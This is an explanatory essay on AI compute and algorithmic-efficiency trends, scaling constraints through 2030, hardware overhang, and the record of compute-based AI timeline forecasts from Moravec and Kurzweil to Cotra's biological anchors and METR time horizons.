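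The missing efficiency seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with the amount of compute, from 7.9-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolated to the 2023 frontier, their results account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the move to the Transformer and a later correction to the balance between model size and training data.

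So a developer who adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only bought more chips would seem to make algorithmic progress every year. However, Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments only up to about 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated the curves to 10²³, a factor of 100,000.

Better data probably explains part of the gain too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, examines nanochat, a program that matches GPT-2 for $73. The original cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. The essay roughly splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the software to the hardware and 8 from better data. Without the hardware factor, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9 times a year. That is well below Ho's guess, but GPT-2 was a small model, so it should show less of the gains if they depend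 on scale.

The price of using a model is a different quantity and has fallen faster. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips, competition between sellers, and distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a large one) all contribute. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of a larger model's performance and took 3% of the compute to train. But someone had to train the larger model first, so a low price for using a model doesn't mean its abilities were cheap to create.

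### The "Moore's Law of Mad Science"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. Nobody has measured such a number, and the eighteen months are a joke on the popular version of Moore's law. His serious claim is that technical progress keeps lowering the skill and resources needed to cause a catastrophe, so a growing number of people could cause one.

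Falling training requirements give this some support. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and warns that dangerous training could move to small clusters that no government monitors. If one consumer chip were enough for such training, controlling access to computing power would no longer work. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023. If the requirement fell threefold each year, matching GPT-4 in 2033 would take 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single gaming card sustaining 10¹⁴ FLOP per second could complete in about 40 days.

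That calculation assumes that efficiency gains measured on huge training runs also apply to one gaming card. Gundlach and colleagues found that they mostly do not. At small scales, the researchers could account for less than a 100-fold improvement over eleven years. If they are right, training a dangerous model from scratch is getting easier much more slowly than the headline figures suggest.

The falling price of using models is better evidence for Yudkowsky's claim. Someone who downloads a capable model does not have to train one, and the model can supply knowledge they lack. But neither trend shows what level of capability would be catastrophic, and the claim leaves out defenders, who also get cheaper models.

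### The hardware overhang argument

A hardware overhang exists when there is much more computing power in the world than advanced AI would need, and only the right software is missing. The argument that this could make AI progress very sudden has four premises:

1. Advanced AI is waiting for a software discovery rather than for more computing power.
2. Computing power keeps getting cheaper and more plentiful during the wait.
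3. Whoever makes the discovery can quickly get hold of a large share of that computing power.
4. More computing power makes the resulting AI much more capable, or lets its owner run many more copies.

A later discovery would therefore lead to a bigger jump. Some people object to pausing AI development for the same reason, arguing that if chip production continues during a pause, developers could catch up quickly once the pause ends.

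Today's spending is evidence against the first premise, at least for current methods. Companies would be unlikely to pay 3.5 times more each year for training if they had more hardware than they could use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that algorithmic progress has mostly benefited large training runs. In an extreme version of its model, better algorithms raise capability only as far as training compute allows, so even a sudden algorithmic advance could not take full effect until companies had more chips.

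Even so, the leading companies use only part of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) attributes about 1.7 million of them to OpenAI, 1.6 million to Google DeepMind, 1.2 million to Anthropic, 1 million to Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million to xAI. Together these make up 38% of the total, or about half if chips take longer to install than Epoch AI assumes.

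Most of the remaining chips are already used to recommend social media posts and advertisements, serve cloud customers and run other companies' models. A frontier developer can still outbid those users. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole xAI data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, plus part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. Strong demand raised the hourly price of renting a chip by about 30%. OpenAI could have expanded roughly ninefold if it had taken over every operating AI chip in the world, but that is small compared with the 10,000-fold growth since 2020.

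The overhang would be far larger if a future kind of AI needed very little compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* predicts such an AI, and therefore a sudden takeoff. Heavy spending on current methods is compatible with this version and would make the jump larger, because the chips would already be there when the discovery came.

### Limits before 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold each year. It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It estimated how much training compute each of four constraints would allow, and expected power to be the tightest.

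The first constraint is power. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 chips that drew 27 megawatts. A run 5,000 times larger would need about 200 times the power, or about 6 gigawatts, if chips become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic doubles that efficiency, and the run lasts three times as long. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 one site could supply 1 to 5 gigawatts and a network of sites could supply 2 to 45 gigawatts, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

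The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the company's internal forecast for 2027 is above 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2026 the largest known site was xAI's Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Running at 40% of peak 16-bit speed, it could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months, which is nearly 30 times the compute used to train Grok 4 but a fourteenth of the 2030 figure.

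For chips, the 2024 estimate was that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 20 million H100-equivalents. A company that could get a fifth of the world's supply would need the world total to reach 100 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If the total grows 2.5 times a year, it will pass 100 million before the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors, limited production in 2025. Epoch AI had named the same bottlenecks in 2024.

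Data looked like a looser limit, though a very uncertain one. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and the indexed web has about 500 trillion. With images, video and audio included, Epoch AI expected enough data for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Since then, developers have come to rely less on existing text, and they spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. This eases the shortage of text, but nobody knows how much training such data can support.

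The last constraint is latency, the unavoidable delay in sending signals through a network of chips. Training proceeds in steps, and each step needs the result of the one before. Developers can process more data per step, but beyond a certain point the extra data improves the model less. The 2024 estimate put the limit from latency at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP, well above the limits from the other constraints. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* finds that chips in very large runs spend more of their time waiting for data, a problem that arises before that limit is reached.

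The 2024 analysis mostly set aside whether anyone would pay for this growth. By May 2026, spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends increasingly on outside money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) judged from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

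### When the largest run outgrows the supply

Even if no single constraint limits them, training runs can't keep growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock of computing power will eventually grow at the same rate. Training runs that grow by a factor of 5 a year would then double their share of the total every year, as long as their length stays the same.

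A run the size of Grok 4's would occupy about 145,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of peak speed. That is roughly 1% of the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 20% in a little over four years and 100% in less than seven. One company is unlikely to get close to 100% of the chips, and it also needs chips for experiments and serving customers.

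AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that world computing capacity will grow 2.25 times a year through 2027 and the leading company's share of it will grow 1.5 times a year. Together, these would increase that company's computing power about 3.4 times a year. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. A developer's share can't keep growing forever, and once it stops, the developer's computing power can grow only as fast as the world's.

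Spending also limits how fast world computing capacity can grow. The largest cloud companies have been raising capital spending by about 70% a year while price-performance has improved 1.49 times a year, so the computing power they can buy has grown about 2.5 times a year. Five more years of 70% growth would turn $1 trillion of annual spending into $14 trillion, more than a tenth of current world output. If spending levelled off, the stock of chips would keep growing for some years as new ones came into service, but the computing power added each year would grow only as fast as price-performance.

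## AI dates predicted from computing power, from Moravec to biological anchors

Forecasters used the price of computing to predict human-level AI long before anyone spent billions of dollars on a training run. They estimated how much computation a human brain does, then extended the price trend to find when that much would become affordable.

### Moravec's retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, because robot vision programs already did similar work. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes

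10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 100 million MIPS.

The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought nobody would use such a machine to do what a person can do. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000, and with computer performance doubling every year, he expected that to happen in the 2020s.

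The hardware Moravec predicted arrived on time if a graphics card counts. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a gaming card launched in 2025 at $999, has a peak of about 56 trillion 32-bit FLOP per second. Moravec's figure is in instructions, which are not equivalent to FLOP because many instructions only move or compare data. Grace (2015), writing for the forecasting group AI Impacts, used a conversion fitted to real computers and put his figure at about 30 trillion FLOP per second, which the card exceeds. An ordinary processor with 16 cores, each completing four instructions per cycle at 5 gigahertz, reaches 320,000 MIPS, about 1/300 of Moravec's figure.

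Moravec also expected a human-like machine to need 100 terabytes of memory, one byte for each connection in the brain. The card has 16 gigabytes, about 6,000 times less.

The estimate was for running a mind, and training one has turned out to need far more computing power. Moravec foresaw that large computers would train programs and copy them into robots, and he suggested using computers 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's own. Training Grok 4 in 100 days would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, roughly a million times the gaming card's speed.

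The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a lack of computing power was what held AI back. Moravec had cited chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition as fields where progress kept pace with hardware. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Hanson pointed out that many researchers avoided those fields because they needed so much computing. They worked instead on problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, which faster chips would not change. Moravec replied that those researchers had made a "giant mistake" by copying only conscious reasoning, when most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous computing power as well as knowledge.

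Moravec defended this with a model in which 1,000 researchers reach human-level AI in year 20, when their computers become powerful enough. Firing all but ten and spending the savings on supercomputers would bring the date forward to year 14 if those ten could make all the discoveries, which Moravec doubted. Hanson answered that the model needed an assumption about how many experiments the work would take. If extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

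Language models have since supported Moravec's side of this argument. They gained much of their knowledge by processing huge amounts of text, which took more computing power than anyone could afford in 1998.

Estimates of the brain's computation varied widely even then. In the same set of commentaries, Anders Sandberg noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would lower the estimate to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. Counting signals between groups of neurons gave 10 billion MIPS. A 10,000-fold range shifts the predicted date by 13 years if computing per dollar doubles every year, or by 27 years if it grows 1.4-fold a year.

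### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that growth in computing would outlast Moore's law. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They spanned five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off, and Kurzweil argued that a new one takes over as the old one reaches its limits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

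On his figures the doubling time was also shrinking, from three years in 1910–1950 to two years in 1950–1966 and one year by 2001. Kurzweil explained this with a feedback loop. Let W be knowledge of how to build computers, and suppose that computation per dollar is proportional to W. Computers help people gain more of this knowledge, so W grows in proportion to itself and to total spending on computing. With constant spending, W grows exponentially. If spending grows at a rate g, then

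dW/dt = k · e^(gt) · W, so W is proportional to e^((k/g) · e^(gt))

where k is a constant. This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (Kurzweil's own algebra ends with t² in the exponent, which grows more slowly, but the curve fitted to the 49 machines is a true double exponential.)

Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection) and predicted that $1,000 would buy this much computing power around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that costs about $1,000, falls short by a factor of about 360 in 32-bit arithmetic. Its advertised speed in 4-bit arithmetic, about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second, is 11 times too low. Adjusting for inflation only about halves either gap.

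Price records do not show the acceleration continuing. Kurzweil's fitted curve has computation per dollar more than doubling each year by 2023. Grace estimated in 2015 that prices fell tenfold in about four years, which means computation per dollar grew 1.8 times a year, and recent estimates for AI chips are 1.4 to 1.5 times. The economist William Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), found that progress changed abruptly from slow to fast around the Second World War. A single change like that can make a century of data look like steady acceleration.

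Nordhaus also tested whether the economy was nearing a singularity, a point after which computers make growth accelerate sharply. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he reasoned that if computers can easily replace other inputs, productivity growth should speed up and capital should take a rising share of income. In his data, which predate today's AI systems, capital's share had been rising but productivity growth had not sped up, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

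Kurzweil called brain-level hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from scanning and copying the brain. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves objected in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level software would require understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch, and that understanding it by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science. They saw a "complexity brake" instead, writing in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) that the brain's structure gets harder to understand as scientists learn more.

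Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had ignored the arguments in Kurzweil's 2005 book. One was that the brain's design has to fit in the genome, which is far too small to describe every connection, so the brain must repeat simpler patterns. Moravec had made a similar point, comparing 100 billion neurons with a few billion bits of genome. The genome's size limits how complicated the design can be but doesn't show how long it takes to work out. AI developers ended up training networks from scratch on data, without first understanding the brain.

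### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to correct the main omission in these forecasts by estimating the computation needed to train an AI system. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The core formula is

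training compute = F × H × D

F is the computation the model does per second when running at human speed. H is the horizon length, roughly how many seconds the model must act before it gets useful feedback. D is the number of such periods the model needs to learn from, and it rises with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model).

Cotra set F at around 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times the central estimate for the brain, to allow for less efficient designs. Based on the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, this implied about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The horizon was the biggest uncertainty, and anything from one second to several years seemed plausible. In round numbers, 10¹⁵ periods would need 10³¹ FLOP if each lasted a second and about 3 × 10³⁸ if each lasted a year. Cotra's medians run from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸.

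Three of the six "anchors" came from short, medium and long horizons. The other three came from the computation a person does while growing up, the computation all nervous systems did during evolution, and the size of the human genome. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra spread 90% of the probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the chance that all of them were far too low.

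The rest of the model works out when that much training becomes affordable. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years for 50 years, that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that spending would rise quickly before slowing to the growth rate of the economy. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

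Cotra's hardware assumption looked optimistic at the time, since performance per dollar had recently been doubling only every three to four years. She gave more weight to the faster trend before 2008, which had lasted longer and continued through several changes of technology. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* put an 80% chance on her hardware milestones being too optimistic. Recent estimates for AI chips imply a doubling about every two years or less, so the milestones have so far been too cautious.

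The same comment objected that Cotra used single numbers for price, algorithms and spending, so the final probabilities left out her uncertainty about them. Including that uncertainty would have made very early and very late dates more likely.

### Can the brain give a date?

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach. He argued that the arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge, and that forecasters can plot only the first. In his view, the brain shows what evolution's design needs, and engineers will use a different one. He compared the approach to predicting, from the brain's 20-watt power consumption, that human-level AI will arrive the year computers can run on 20 watts.

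The comparison goes too far, because the performance of neural networks improves predictably with training compute and nobody has found a similar relationship with watts. But that doesn't show that the brain is a good guide to how much compute AI will need. Yudkowsky also argued that brain-based estimates would tend to give dates that are too late, because researchers keep finding methods that need less compute and rarely lose them.

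Cotra's model does account for better methods, but it assumes they reduce the compute needed at a steady rate. Yudkowsky estimated that, at this rate, methods from before the Transformer could have matched GPT-2 with only about twice the compute. Gundlach and colleagues later measured much larger savings from the Transformer, which supports the complaint.

*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argued that most of the critique was directed at assumptions the report explicitly did not make about how developers would build transformative AI and how directly the compute estimates translate into a date.

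Yudkowsky's essay, an imagined dialogue, opens with Moravec predicting human-level AI for about 2010. Other readers of Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*, dispute that he predicted this. In the book, Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to be powerful enough for human-level AI before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to match them by 2030. A passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years" points to 2028. The method has already failed if Moravec meant 2010, but it can't yet be judged if he meant 2028. His 1998 paper supports the later date, since he argued there that nobody would use a supercomputer just to imitate a person. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec may have changed his argument in the ten years after the book.

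### How the 2020 forecast fared

Alexander looked back at Cotra's forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026. By then most forecasters expected human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The essay draws on John Crox's comparison of Epoch AI's data with the inputs to Cotra's forecast and to Tom Davidson's 2023 update. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices, but they ignored the trend towards longer training runs and put algorithmic progress at 30% a year, far below the measured 200%.

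Altogether, they expected effective compute (training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's data showed 10.7-fold growth. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale. By Astral Codex Ten's count, the model had about twelve orders of magnitude to cover, which takes 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers and got a date of 2030.

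Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to train image classifiers halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers improve faster on narrow benchmarks. Keeping the 16-month figure would have closed about a third of the gap on algorithms.

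Alexander concludes that the method was sound and that one bad input made the answer wrong. The corrected date of 2030 is weak evidence for that, because it matches other forecasters' opinions rather than an observed event. It also depends on algorithms improving threefold each year, which is uncertain. Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold, and with that figure the twelve orders of magnitude would take less than eight years.

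Some critics reject the defence on other grounds, saying that reasoning models, which do much more computation while answering, are the kind of new method Yudkowsky expected. GPT-5 probably took no more than about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times more than the last. Much of the recent progress therefore came from something Cotra's model did not track. Others reply that reasoning brought a one-off gain worth about two years, because long answers soon cost more than hiring a person.

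Critics also object to the anchors themselves. Most of the computation in the evolution anchor came from nematode worms, which have little to do with how human intelligence arose. Astral Codex Ten answers that the extreme anchors cancel out and that using only the most plausible one barely changes the result. The critics see little reason to trust the other anchors in an estimate that includes this one. Yudkowsky thinks the report should be judged only on whether its conclusion was right.

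### What replaced the brain

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, sets its target by what AI systems can do, measured by their time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model completes tasks of that length with a 50% success rate. Astral Codex Ten reports that the group guessed AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development.

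This kind of model treats computing power as an input to research. Developers need it for training runs and for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so if the supply of chips grows more slowly, the time horizon does too. AI systems that take over some of the research can speed up algorithmic progress even if the number of chips stays the same.

The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach three 40-hour weeks in about 8 months and three months of full-time work in about 15. This extrapolation assumes that computing power and research effort will keep growing as they have. The threshold is also a guess, and Astral Codex Ten warns that a horizon of several weeks in real work may correspond to a very different number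 on METR's tests.
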